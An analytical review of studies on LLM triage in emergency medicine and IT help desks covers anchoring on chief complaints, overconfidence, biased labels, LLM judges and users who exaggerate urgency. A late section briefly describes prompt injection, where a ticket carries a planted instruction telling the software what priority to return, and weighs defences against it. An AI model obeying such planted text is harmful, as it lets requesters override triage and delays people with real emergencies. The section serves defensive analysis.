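| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
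| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

On the simulated conversations, no model's score reached 0.5 at any checkpoint. The turns after the complaint made no clear difference for four models and lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Predictions clustered at levels 2 and 3 throughout, and every model under-triaged level 1 patients. The models agreed with each other far more than with the recorded levels (average QWK between pairs was about 0.7), so a vote among them would mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

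Each checkpoint was a separate prompt, and the model never saw its earlier answers. At the last checkpoint it read the whole conversation at once, just as it had read the record. Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 0.701 to 0.346 must therefore come from what the conversation contains or how it is written, rather than from sticking to an earlier answer.

Extra turns brought no clear gain in the clinician-written conversations either, but performance leveled off much higher than in the simulated ones. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B did about as well on the clinician-written conversations as on the structured records. This isn't a clean comparison, because the cases are different and the sample is small (the 95% interval for Gemma 4 31B runs from 0.37 to 0.83), but it suggests that much of the drop comes from the simulated conversations rather than from the conversational format itself.

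More reasoning didn't help on the full simulated conversations, where the plain prompt gave all six models their best score. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.346 to 0.289, and a prompt with explicit steps did slightly worse. GPT-5.5 gained from reasoning after four turns (0.316 to 0.366) but lost the advantage later. Srirag and colleagues also sampled five answers and took the most common one, which cut Gemma 4 E4B's score from 0.339 to 0.159. This is odd because a vote over five answers to the same prompt should land near the single answer, so some of these losses may come more from the set-up than the method.

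### Deleting, delaying and shuffling turns

Srirag and colleagues edited the simulated transcripts to find out which part of the conversation the models were using. They deleted the first four turns, moved them to the end, shuffled the order of the exchanges, or deleted stretches from the middle. A model that depends on the first complaint should perform worse without the opening turns, but not without the middle ones.

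The table shows the change in QWK compared with the unedited transcript.

| Model | Opening deleted, first checkpoint | Opening deleted, last checkpoint | Opening moved to the end, last checkpoint | Shuffled, first checkpoint | Shuffled, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.069 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.124 | −0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.092 | −0.009 |
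| Gemma 4 31B | −0.085 | −0.010 | +0.013 | −0.153 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −0.206 | −0.089 | −0.034 | −0.253 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −0.126 | −0.040 | −0.020 | −0.163 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.169 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.219 | +0.018 |

The four turns of complaint seem to affect the models' scores more than eight turns of follow-up. The evidence for the complaint's effect comes from the first checkpoint, where five of the six models did clearly worse without it. Deleting the first half of everything after the complaint changed the final score by at most about 0.01.

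The evidence that models rely on the first complaint is much weaker at the last checkpoint. Deleting the opening had no statistically clear effect there on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.5's changes are also no larger than its random variation. Its score at the first checkpoint moved by up to 0.02 between runs when only middle turns were deleted, which doesn't change the input at that checkpoint.

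The shuffling result is even harder to reconcile with anchoring. When the models saw all the turns in shuffled order, none scored clearly differently than on the original order. Moving the complaint to the end also made no clear difference. The researchers interpret the shuffling result as a sign that whatever comes first fixes the decision, but in that case a transcript that opened with a random exchange would still score badly once the model had seen every turn. The complaint's content may matter a lot to these models, but its position apparently matters very little once they have the whole conversation.

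Another experiment in the paper explains why deleting the opening had so little effect. When the researchers asked the models to guess the complaint from the later turns alone, the guesses were fairly close to the original. In the two models the paper highlights, average similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 across ESI levels, where 1 is a perfect match. Nurses and patients keep referring back to the main problem, so the models can still infer much of the complaint without the opening. A small effect from deletion could mean either that a model doesn't rely on the complaint or that it inferred the complaint from later turns.

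In the clinician-written conversations, Gemma 4 E4B used information that came after the first complaint. The largest deletion of middle turns lowered its QWK by 0.300 at the second checkpoint and 0.188 at the fourth, and both intervals exclude zero. The paper's summary omits this result and describes the effect of deleting middle turns as near zero for every model.

None of these edits isolates the effect of the first complaint, because each one removes or moves information. A test of the complaint as a surface cue would keep the patient's facts the same and change only which symptom the patient mentions first. Some reliance on the complaint is correct, because the first two ESI decision points depend largely on it and on the initial vital signs.

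### When models and clinicians chose to decide

After four turns, a nurse can still wait for more information before choosing a triage level. In a further test, Srirag and colleagues gave the models the same option at each checkpoint, with a forced decision at the end. Depending on the model, 36% to 74% of decisions on the simulated conversations came by the second checkpoint. Three clinicians did the same exercise on 50 of the conversations and tended to wait longer.

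The clinicians scored far higher than any model on those 50 conversations, with QWKs of 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215, while the two smallest models scored close to zero. If cases are spread evenly over the levels, a QWK of 0.93 is equivalent to about 14 one-level errors in 50 cases.

The three clinicians were a doctor with two years in emergency medicine, a nurse with one year, and a doctor with three months. They had not seen the correct levels or the models' answers. All three became co-authors, which isn't ideal, but that alone seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 0.6.

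Early commitment is a poor explanation for the gap, though. The models' forced answers hadn't improved with more turns, so waiting would probably not have helped. The option to wait may even have lowered their scores. Gemma 4 31B scored between 0.46 and 0.50 when it had to answer at every checkpoint of the full set, well above its 0.295 here. Perhaps these 50 cases were unusually hard for models, or the new instructions confused them. The paper doesn't give forced scores for the same 50 cases, so we can't tell. The clinicians didn't have to answer after four turns, so we also don't know how much the rest of the conversation improved their judgment.

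### Red flags and surprisal

The turns after the complaint contain information that separates urgent patients from minor ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 can find it when asked. Srirag and colleagues tested whether missed details could explain the plateau by asking both models to list red flags, such as signs of stroke or a dangerous heart rate, from everything after the complaint. Level 1 patients had an average of 3.8 flags that both models found, and level 5 patients had 1.8. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8.

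A model that can list a red flag when prompted can still fail to use it in triage. Suppose a patient comes in with a sore throat and says ten turns later that he can't swallow his own saliva. If the prompt is for red flags and has a slot for threatened airways, the model fills it in. If the prompt is only for a triage score from 1 to 5, the model has to pick out the remark unprompted, match it to a decision point and let it override an otherwise ordinary sore throat. Similarly, a probe can detect an emergency in a model's activations even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

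For a closer look, the researchers measured surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct level:

S = −ln p(correct level)

If the model is certain of the correct level, surprisal is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over the five levels, surprisal is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. When surprisal rises by Δ, the probability of the correct level is multiplied by e^(−Δ).

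In the simulated conversations, the average surprisal of the correct level rose by 0.74 to 1.82 nats between the first and last checkpoints. Its probability therefore fell to about half its starting value in the mildest case (e^(−0.74) ≈ 0.48) and about a sixth in the worst (e^(−1.82) ≈ 0.16). These figures cover only the four open models, because the others don't expose the necessary probabilities. The probabilities in the table are typical values (geometric means) computed from the reported averages.

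| Model | Probability of correct level, first 4 turns | Probability of correct level, all turns | Multiplied by | Multiplied by, clinician-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 5.2% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.1% | 2.4% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.14% | 0.04% | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.021% | 0.003% | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The paper's conclusion is that more evidence moves the models away from the truth. The rise in surprisal is alarming, but it partly measures the models' confidence. Gemma 4 31B has the worst surprisal in the table but the best QWK on the simulated conversations, which is possible because surprisal penalises confident errors heavily. For example, a model might wrongly favour level 3 and give the correct level a probability of 10%. If it grows more confident as it reads on and that probability drops to 1%, surprisal rises by 2.3 nats even though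 the answer stays the same. Much of the rise could come from a model growing more confident in both its right and wrong answers as the transcript gets longer.

That would still be a fault, and a dangerous one in triage, because an answer given with 99% confidence gives nobody a reason to check it. But the fault would be overconfidence, which can be explained without anchoring. The pattern also didn't hold for Gemma 4 E4B on the clinician-written conversations, where the probability of the correct level nearly doubled.

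### What the simulated patients know

The correct triage level for each simulated conversation comes from a real patient's record, so the test is fair only if the conversation matches that patient. This is doubtful for 375 of the 425 conversations, which come from a generator that *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes. One LLM plays the patient and knows only a persona, the chief complaint and a pain level. Another plays the nurse and can request the recorded vital signs. When the nurse asks how the pain started or whether it spreads, the patient LLM has to make up an answer.

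Suppose the record says "abdominal pain" and level 3, and the simulated patient adds that the pain came on suddenly and she nearly fainted. Level 2 might now be the better answer, but the test would mark it wrong. Under these conditions, the complaint and the vital signs are the parts of the conversation most closely tied to the recorded level, and much of the rest could be noise. A plateau after the first four turns is then roughly what one would expect, even from a good model. An emergency specialist who reviewed 50 of the generated conversations largely agreed with the simulated nurse about their red flags, which shows that the conversations are coherent but not that they fit the recorded level.

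The clinicians' scores are the best evidence against this objection. If invented details had spoiled the link between conversation and level, the three clinicians could hardly have scored 0.89 or more. Their agreement with the assigned levels is surprisingly high, given that those levels came from nurses who saw the actual patients, and the paper doesn't explain it. Taken at face value, the scores mean that the conversations contained the information needed and the models didn't use it well.

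The other 50 conversations come from the generator in Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), *ELICITED*, which ties each accepted disclosure to an entry in the record and hides the ESI level from both speakers. Here the patient's answers do seem to help predict the level. A simple statistical classifier, given the facts disclosed by the tenth round of questions, matched the recorded level in 59% of cases, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

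Zhu and colleagues also gave completed conversations to more recent models. Claude Fable 5 reached a QWK of 0.517 and under-triaged 41% of patients, while GPT-5.6 reached 0.400 and under-triaged 37%. The cases have a different mix of triage levels, so these scores don't show how much the newer models have improved, but they make it unlikely that the weakness was limited to the six models in the anchoring study.

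### BayesBench and other tests of updating

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, looked at the general question of how models change their minds as evidence arrives. Their simplest test has an exact right answer. A model watches a coin of unknown bias and gives the probability that the next flip will be heads. If all biases are equally likely at the outset, the ideal estimate after t flips with h heads is

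(1 + h) / (2 + t)

After ten flips with eight heads, for example, this gives 9/12, or 0.75. The seven open models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually moved their estimates in the right direction. The smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often became nearly certain when the evidence supported only moderate confidence. Such overconfidence would raise surprisal in the triage conversations.

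BayesBench also has a medical triage test. Its 100 cases are split equally among four classes (emergency, urgent, observation and routine). In each case, the patient reveals five to eight details, one per turn, starting with the chief complaint. The average error stayed roughly flat from the first turn to the last, which is consistent with the plateau.

But the same models did respond to the later turns. Alarming details raised their urgency estimates more than neutral or reassuring ones did, and important details changed the estimates more than minor ones. An LLM had labelled the details beforehand. The flat average also hides some progress. Larger models got better at recognising emergencies and routine cases, but they handled the two middle classes badly. Depending on the model, 54% to 95% of urgent cases ended up classified as emergencies. Some of the simulated patients exaggerated or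 played down their symptoms, and Samanta and colleagues conclude that the main failures come from combining the details with the patient's style of reporting and turning them into a triage level.

BayesBench's results therefore only partly match those of the anchoring study. Its models often fail to turn later evidence into the right level, but the cause doesn't seem to be anchoring on the complaint. Srirag and colleagues' models mostly chose levels 2 and 3 and under-rated the sickest patients, while BayesBench's favored the extremes of the scale and rarely missed an emergency. The scales may explain part of this difference, because ESI level 1 is narrower than "emergency". BayesBench's models are also much older, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the comparison is weak evidence.

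In diagnosis, strong models use late evidence. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revealed 1,035 cases piece by piece and let models answer at any turn. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, and many were wrong, but the models could revise them. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini was right in 76.5% of its first answers and 94.8% of its final ones, almost the same as when it saw everything at once (95.5%). *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) similarly found that after a wrong premature diagnosis, models ranked the correct one first in 49% to 78% of cases once they had seen enough evidence. However, exam-style cases build towards a single diagnosis, which makes late evidence easier to use than in triage, where the details have to be combined into a triage level.

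Anchoring in the strict sense does occur when the prompt includes an earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, changing only the "previous" estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 percentage points. Copying the previous estimate would have raised it by 80 points. Some change is defensible, because an earlier assessment normally reflects the patient's history, but here the researchers had picked the number themselves.

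Strong signs of worsening breathing still raised even this model's estimate by 45 points, and equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Its predictions were only slightly better than chance to begin with, so it may be a poor guide to more capable systems. But the pull of an earlier estimate matters for any triage tool that reassesses waiting patients and includes its last rating in the prompt. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced the pull by only 1.3 points, and its average error went up.

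## Urgent wording in IT tickets and incident reports

Research on IT tickets has mostly measured how often a system agrees with support staff's past decisions. It describes how these systems work and suggests several ways the word "urgent" could raise a ticket's priority, but researchers have barely measured that effect. Medical researchers have tested the effect of wording by changing a phrase in a case and counting how often the system's decision changed.

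### How TickIt decides what to escalate

TickIt, the tool in use at Volcano Engine, doesn't rate impact and urgency. It sorts tickets into categories that match the teams who might have to act, such as system failure, customer complaint and loss of assets. Everything else goes into "Others" and needs no escalation. *TickIt* describes the procedure:

1. A customer opens a ticket and starts a chat with a support analyst.
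2. Each time the customer and analyst exchange messages, TickIt analyses the conversation again.
3. A prompt tells an LLM to act as an expert on the cloud platform, gives examples of the categories, and asks for its reasoning followed by a category.
4. If the category isn't "Others", the LLM summarises the problem and names the product concerned.
5. A program turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of problems already escalated. A close match gets linked to the existing problem, and a new problem triggers an alert to the responsible team.
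6. The person who receives the alert can vote it up or down, and the votes later serve as training data.

The repeated analysis helps customers who describe their problem too calmly at first. Someone who reports "a login issue" and mentions ten messages later that the whole company is locked out is assessed again. But repeated analysis also gives an impatient customer more chances to set off an alert. If each analysis had a 1% risk of a false alarm, thirty independent analyses would produce at least one false alarm for 26% of harmless tickets. Analyses of the same chat aren't independent, so the real rate would be lower, but the risk still grows with every message.

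Customer managers want to hear about furious customers, so anger is legitimate evidence for the category routed to them, even when the bug is trivial. Anger becomes a surface cue when it leads the LLM to send the same ticket to the on-call engineers as a system failure. The study's scores can't distinguish these outcomes because they count every category except "Others" as an escalation. The summary in step 4 may remove much of the tone, but the LLM has already decided to escalate by then.

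### What TickIt's scores leave out

From August to December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff voted on 472 of the escalations and approved about 81%. The developers used 312 of these tickets to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and 160 to test it. In the table, precision is the share of a method's escalations that were correct, and recall is the share of tickets deserving escalation that it escalated.

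| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model with a neural classifier | 0.753 | 0.856 | 0.801 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance's LLM) with a reasoning prompt | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| The same, with similar past tickets in the prompt | 0.810 | 0.892 | 0.849 |
| Fine-tuned Doubao-Pro with a reasoning prompt | 0.818 | 0.912 | 0.862 |

TickIt had already escalated all 160 test tickets in live use, so the 91% recall doesn't account for serious faults that it missed because customers described them too calmly. Any such faults would be among the 18,054 tickets that TickIt didn't escalate, which nobody voted on.

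The selection also makes the test easy to pass. If 81% of the test tickets deserved escalation, a program that escalated every ticket would have a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.90, which is higher than the F1 score of any method in the table.

The developers also report that tickets escalated by TickIt took 39% less time to resolve than tickets that staff escalated by hand. But the two groups contain different tickets, and a system that escalated trivial problems because customers exaggerated them would do well on this measure, since trivial problems are quick to fix.

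The developers' warning about exaggerated and bland descriptions comes from a review of TickIt's mistakes. It is useful because they run such a system, but *TickIt* gives no count of these errors, and the developers didn't rewrite any tickets to confirm the cause. The same review includes the sentence "Multiple instances have encountered errors," which is ambiguous for reasons unrelated to tone. It can describe a critical fault in the servers that customers rent for heavy computing, but for scheduled data-processing jobs it often means only that a few retries failed. A system that misjudges this sentence may lack information about which product the customer is using.

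### Extracting keywords before the decision

Incidents in cloud services come with large amounts of noisy text, and Microsoft's COMET removes much of it before assigning an incident to a team. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a component called AutoExtractor first discards log entries that aren't critical. An LLM then extracts keywords from the rest, with the help of specialist knowledge about the services, and COMET uses the keywords to choose the team. The system ran on several Microsoft services for more than six months, and its developers report higher accuracy and a shorter time to mitigation.

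This order could reduce the influence of tone, because a good list of keywords would keep the failing component and drop the pleading around it. But the extractor could easily keep "urgent" as a keyword. COMET's accuracy doesn't show whether tone has less influence, because it measures whether incidents reached the right team, and a database fault belongs with the database team whether it is trivial or catastrophic.

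### Models trained on past priorities

Lê and Ait Bachir (2025) compared ways to predict a ticket's impact and urgency, which a matrix then turns into a priority. They tried 30 combinations of standard methods on embeddings from a general-purpose language model. They also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model far smaller than current LLMs, and added a second, numerical input, the time between the ticket's submission and its resolution deadline.

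The fine-tuned model did much better, with F1 scores of 0.87 for impact and 0.70 for urgency, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for the best embedding method. Its accuracy on impact was 98.3%, which is less impressive than it sounds because 94.7% of all tickets have the same impact label.

The extra number makes the comparison hard to interpret. Many desks set a time target according to priority, as the Cabinet Office does. If the desk's software calculated the resolution date in a similar way, the model could infer the priority from the number. Lê and Ait Bachir treat the number as information about complexity and urgency, and they give no score for the fine-tuned model without it. Part of that model's lead could therefore come from the deadline field rather than the ticket's text. A new ticket might not have a deadline until somebody has set its priority, in which case the model would lack this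 number when the desk needs a prediction.

They attribute the lower F1 score for urgency than for impact to subjective labels, which depend partly on user behaviour. This is plausible, but by QWK the model did slightly better on urgency (0.86) than on impact (0.82), because about 80% of its urgency errors were only one level off. The gap in F1 scores is therefore weak evidence that users' exaggeration distorted the labels.

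Before training, Lê and Ait Bachir converted all text to lower case and removed leftover special characters. "URGENT" therefore became "urgent", so the model could learn to react to the word but not to its capitalization.

### How exaggeration gets into the labels

A model trained on old tickets learns to predict the recorded priority, but help desk staff need to know the severity. The two can differ when the requester influenced the record. In GLPI's standard setup, for example, users state the urgency themselves. If users who write "urgent" in the text also tend to select "high" in the urgency field, the word predicts the label very well, even when nothing serious has happened.

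A hypothetical help desk shows why measuring accuracy can't reveal the problem. The desk has 1,000 old tickets, of which 100 are serious. The word "urgent" appears in 100 tickets, but only 50 of those are serious, and the other 50 serious tickets are calmly worded. Requesters marked every ticket containing the word as high priority and every other ticket as normal. One model assigns priority only by whether the word appears, and another judges severity perfectly.

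| Measure | Model that follows "urgent" | Model that judges severity perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the requesters' labels | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement after technicians correct half of the wrong labels | 95% | 95% |
| Serious tickets it rates as high priority | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The worse model has higher accuracy on the original labels. The two models tie once technicians have corrected half of the 100 wrong labels, and the better model scores higher only after they correct more than that. Real labels don't follow a single word so closely, but the same problem arises whenever label errors correlate with a cue in the text, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

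How often staff correct the first priority is therefore important. Pope and Sillito (2026) used public engineering records from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, to compare 810 tasks that arose from reviews of past incidents with 492 other tasks. The table shows the share of tasks at each main priority level when the priority was first set and when it was last recorded.

| Priority | After incidents, first → last | Other tasks, first → last |
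|---|---|---|
| Unbreak Now! (drop everything else) | 4.8% → 3.7% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| High | 26.9% → 29.0% | 11.4% → 10.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% → 36.4% | 22.6% → 24.2% |
| Needs Triage (no priority yet) | 27.8% → 21.9% | 57.7% → 55.1% |

Priority changes were about twice as common for the tasks that followed incidents (21% compared with 10%), and more than half of all changes lowered the priority. The reductions could mean that people overstated urgency at first, but a task can also become less pressing once engineers have put a temporary fix in place. The study didn't examine the wording of the tasks or who chose the first priority, and it covered engineering tasks rather than requests from office workers.

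The largest movement in the table is out of "Needs Triage". Those tasks got a real priority for the first time, so nobody was correcting an exaggerated one.

The figures also can't show that the unchanged priorities were right. More than half of the ordinary tasks never received a priority. Priority had no clear relationship with how long a task stayed open, although the few "Unbreak Now!" tasks typically closed within about 12 hours. If changing a label from "High" to "Medium" makes little practical difference, engineers have little reason to correct a wrong label, and a model trained on the records would learn the mistake.

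### Prompted models and bug reports

An LLM that works only from a prompt hasn't learned one desk's labels, but it could still treat the word "urgent" as evidence of both higher urgency and higher impact. The ticket about the email-signature logo is a P5 under the Cabinet Office's matrix. If "URGENT!!!" leads the LLM to rate urgency as high, the ticket becomes a P3. If the LLM also infers from the wording that several people are affected, and raises impact from low to medium, the ticket becomes a P2 and calls for an incident team. Asking for separate ratings of impact and urgency doesn't prevent this, because the LLM derives both from the same text.

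Results on bug reports hint that something similar happens with technical labels. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic on 75 reports about EDK II, an open-source project for the firmware that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Each model rated each report as low, medium or high priority. The prompt contained rules for the project and, as examples, the other reports with their recorded priorities. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the recorded priority for 67.1% of reports, compared with 42.7% for always answering "medium".

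One of the rules in the prompt is that a fix for a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, isn't automatically high priority in this project. Its priority depends on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in the firmware. Siavash and colleagues developed the rules by revising the prompt and concluded that this one was necessary for correct predictions, so the models had probably been giving too much weight to the mention of a CVE. The error is understandable, and a good example of a shortcut, because a CVE is evidence of severity in many other settings. The study doesn't report results with and without the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

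The study also shows that recorded priorities can be unstable within one project. When the researchers included up to five similar reports from EDK II's older bug tracker in the prompt, accuracy fell for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 67.1% to 54.2%. (The researchers write that all ten did worse, but their results include a small gain for Claude Opus 4.7.) Siavash and colleagues think the old tracker followed different priority conventions. They also suspect that the identity of the person reporting a bug affects its priority, although they had no data to test this. If they are right, a model could score better against these labels by taking the reporter's identity into account.

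Umer, Liu and Illahi deliberately included emotional features of the report among the inputs to their 2019 bug-prioritisation model, which Siavash and colleagues summarise. The model's scores improved substantially across projects. Using emotion is sensible if upset people tend to report more severe bugs, but it would also raise the scores if their reports merely tend to be given higher priorities.

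### The missing wording test

A test on pairs of tickets that differ only in the urgent wording could distinguish these explanations. *TickIt*, Lê and Ait Bachir, and Siavash and colleagues report no such test, and no controlled results for capitals, anger or job titles. Companies may have run such tests on their own tickets, but these studies don't show how often adding "urgent" changes how a ticket is triaged.

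Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting customer requests with its model Claude, warns that Claude might give priority to a dissatisfied customer's emotion over the underlying problem, and suggests an instruction to ignore emotions. The guide doesn't measure how often the problem occurs or how well the instruction works. Its examples also sort requests by what the customer wants, such as a refund or the status of an order, so they don't show how emotion affects urgency ratings.

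The medical results make an effect in IT plausible, but they are a poor guide to its size. The largest study of tone in patients' messages excluded the word "URGENT". The earlier study tested messages written entirely in capitals, which is a different cue from one capitalized word in a subject line, and neither study used a priority matrix.

### Why a score from another LLM doesn't help

A company that distrusts its old labels might ask a second LLM to grade the first one's priorities. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, the March 2026 study whose scoring rubric favours escalation, explains why this can fail. It describes the judge's average score as

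E[F | k, x] = E[Y | k, x] + bₖ(x)

Here F is the judge's score for triage system k on ticket x, and Y is the score from a human review. The term bₖ(x) is the judge's bias, which can vary by system and by ticket. Grading more tickets averages out random noise but doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose system A relies on the word "urgent" and should score 0.70 on average, while system B judges severity and should score 0.75. If the judge also relies on that word, it might score A 0.10 too high and B correctly. A then ranks above B, 0.80 to 0.75, and grading more tickets only makes this wrong result look more certain. The study proves that when the judge's bias varies between systems, no method that uses only the judge's scores can guarantee finding the best system.

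The researchers' solution is to have people review some of the tickets and use the differences between their scores and the judge's to correct the averages:

corrected score = average of F + average of (A / π) × (Y − F)

The variable A is 1 if a person reviewed the ticket and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the ticket would be chosen for review. A reviewed ticket that had a 10% chance of being chosen therefore counts ten times, to represent similar tickets that nobody reviewed.

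The correction can require a lot of human review. In a test on general chatbot answers, scored against human ratings, the method identified the best of six models in 20% of trials when people reviewed 5% of the answers, and in 45% when they reviewed half. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The models were close in quality, which made the best one hard to identify.

The correction can remove the judge's bias only if the human scores don't share it. In the study's test on 5,000 support tickets, the human scores (Y) came from the priorities that support agents had originally assigned, and nobody reviewed the tickets again. The judge, gpt-5.2-chat, also saw those priorities in its prompt, labelled as the true ones. If an agent had rated a ticket "high" because the customer sounded desperate, the judge would be told to reward a model for doing the same. The human score would reward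 it too, so the correction wouldn't remove the bias.

The reported accuracy of about 0.85 also reflects lenient scoring, which gives 0.8 for an answer one level off and 0.5 for an answer two levels off. A system that was exactly right on a quarter of tickets and one level off on the rest would score 0.85. Answering "medium" every time would score 0.72 if the tickets were spread evenly over the five levels, and more if they clustered in the middle. A model that rated every ticket containing "urgent" one level too high would lose only 0.2 points on each of them.

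The method chose the same system, gpt-5-nano with a short prompt, in all 40 trials on these tickets. All three candidates had about the same accuracy, but the final score subtracted a penalty for long answers. The chosen system was limited to 20 tokens per answer, while the others could use 200 or 300. Its selection in every trial therefore reflects answer length and is almost no evidence of how well the systems judged urgency.

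## Users who exaggerate urgency or plant instructions

A minimal-pair test changes one ticket and keeps every other user's wording fixed, so it doesn't measure how users adapt. In real use, people notice what gets a quick answer. If "urgent" moves a ticket up the queue, more users will type it, and the word becomes weaker evidence of urgency. A few may also write text aimed at the LLM itself. Most experiments on this behaviour use neighbouring tasks such as refunds, account changes and purchasing, so their success rates don't carry over directly to triage.

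### Distress, exaggeration and prompt injection

The payroll clerk whose backups keep failing might write, "Please help, I'm terrified we'll lose everyone's pay records." This is honest distress, because her tone has changed but her facts are true. The user who wants a new logo in his email signature might exaggerate by adding "URGENT", which is only a cue, or by inventing a client meeting at noon, which is a false fact. Prompt injection is text inside a submitted case that the model treats as an instruction, such as a passage in the logo ticket telling the software which priority to return.

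| What the user does | What changes in the input | What a defence has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest distress | The tone, while the facts stay true | Get the facts, by asking questions or passing the case to a person |
| Exaggeration | A cue word or a false fact | Check the claim against something the user doesn't control |
| Prompt injection | Text that works as an instruction | Stop submitted text from steering the model, and limit what the model can do |

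A defence against one of these can be useless or harmful when applied to another. Telling the LLM to ignore emotion might keep the clerk's fear from affecting the ticket's priority, but it wouldn't stop the invented meeting from doing so. A filter for planted instructions would also miss the meeting, because a false deadline is ordinary ticket text. A desk that treats every upset writer as an exaggerator will delay help for people with real emergencies.

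*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an LLM agent that responds to honest distress by asking the customer questions before deciding where to send the case. In tests on synthetic scenarios, it classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system. Automated graders agreed with human graders 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. The lower agreement is a reason not to rely on software alone to judge a customer's emotional state.

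### How "urgent" loses its value

Suppose one ticket in ten is severe, and "urgent" appears in 80% of severe tickets but only 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a ticket containing the word is severe:

P(severe | "urgent") = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

The numerator is the share of all tickets that are severe and contain "urgent", and the denominator is the share that contain "urgent". A ticket therefore has a 47% chance of being severe if it contains the word, compared with 10% for tickets overall, and a desk that prioritizes tickets containing the word does fairly well.

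Then users learn that it works, and 60% of the other tickets include it:

P(severe | "urgent") = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

That is barely more than the 10% the desk could assume about a ticket nobody has opened.

To see who loses, take 1,000 tickets and a desk that handles all those with the word first, in random order within each group.

| | 10% of other tickets say "urgent" | 60% of other tickets say "urgent" |
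|---|---|---|
| Tickets with the word | 170 | 620 |
| Harmless tickets among them | 90 | 540 |
| Average place of a severe ticket with the word | about 85 | about 310 |
| Average place of a severe ticket without it | about 585 | about 810 |

The 20 severe tickets with calm wording end up furthest back in the queue. The 80 severe tickets that say "urgent" are also delayed, because they now share the front of the queue with 540 harmless ones.

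But users still have as much reason to type "urgent" when it means almost nothing as they had when it was good evidence. If F of N tickets contain the word, the average place in the queue is about F/2 with it and F + (N − F)/2 without it. The difference is N/2, or 500 places here, however many people write "urgent".

An LLM may not adjust either. It learned about "urgent" from its training data and prompt, not from this month's queue, so it could keep treating the word as if the 47% still held. Retraining on recent tickets won't fix this if requesters' exaggeration has also inflated the priority labels.

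### Strategic classification

Researchers call this problem strategic classification: people change their inputs, at some cost, to get a favourable decision. In the usual setting, which *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) traces to Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker publishes a rule first. A person whose true features are x then submits the version z that gives the largest value of

benefit(z) − cost(x, z)

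The standard examples are loans, hiring and law school admissions, where changing an application takes some effort. Typing "urgent" takes no effort, so the theory predicts that everybody who wants a faster answer will do it unless honesty or the risk of discovery deters them. Inventing a client meeting is slightly riskier because somebody might ask about it.

Some of the ways users adapt to triage rules are helpful. For example, if a help desk responds faster to tickets that state the error message and the number of people affected, users who truthfully add those details make triage easier.

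Even if a desk keeps its rule secret, people will still try to improve their outcome, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out. Triage rules are also easy to guess, as experience with human triage shows.

### Patients who learned what to say

For *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) spent about 600 hours observing three English general practices, two of which sent every request to a triage doctor through an online system. One practice's inbox could receive more than 300 requests a day. Patients described learning to signal urgency with phrases such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient", or with attached photographs.

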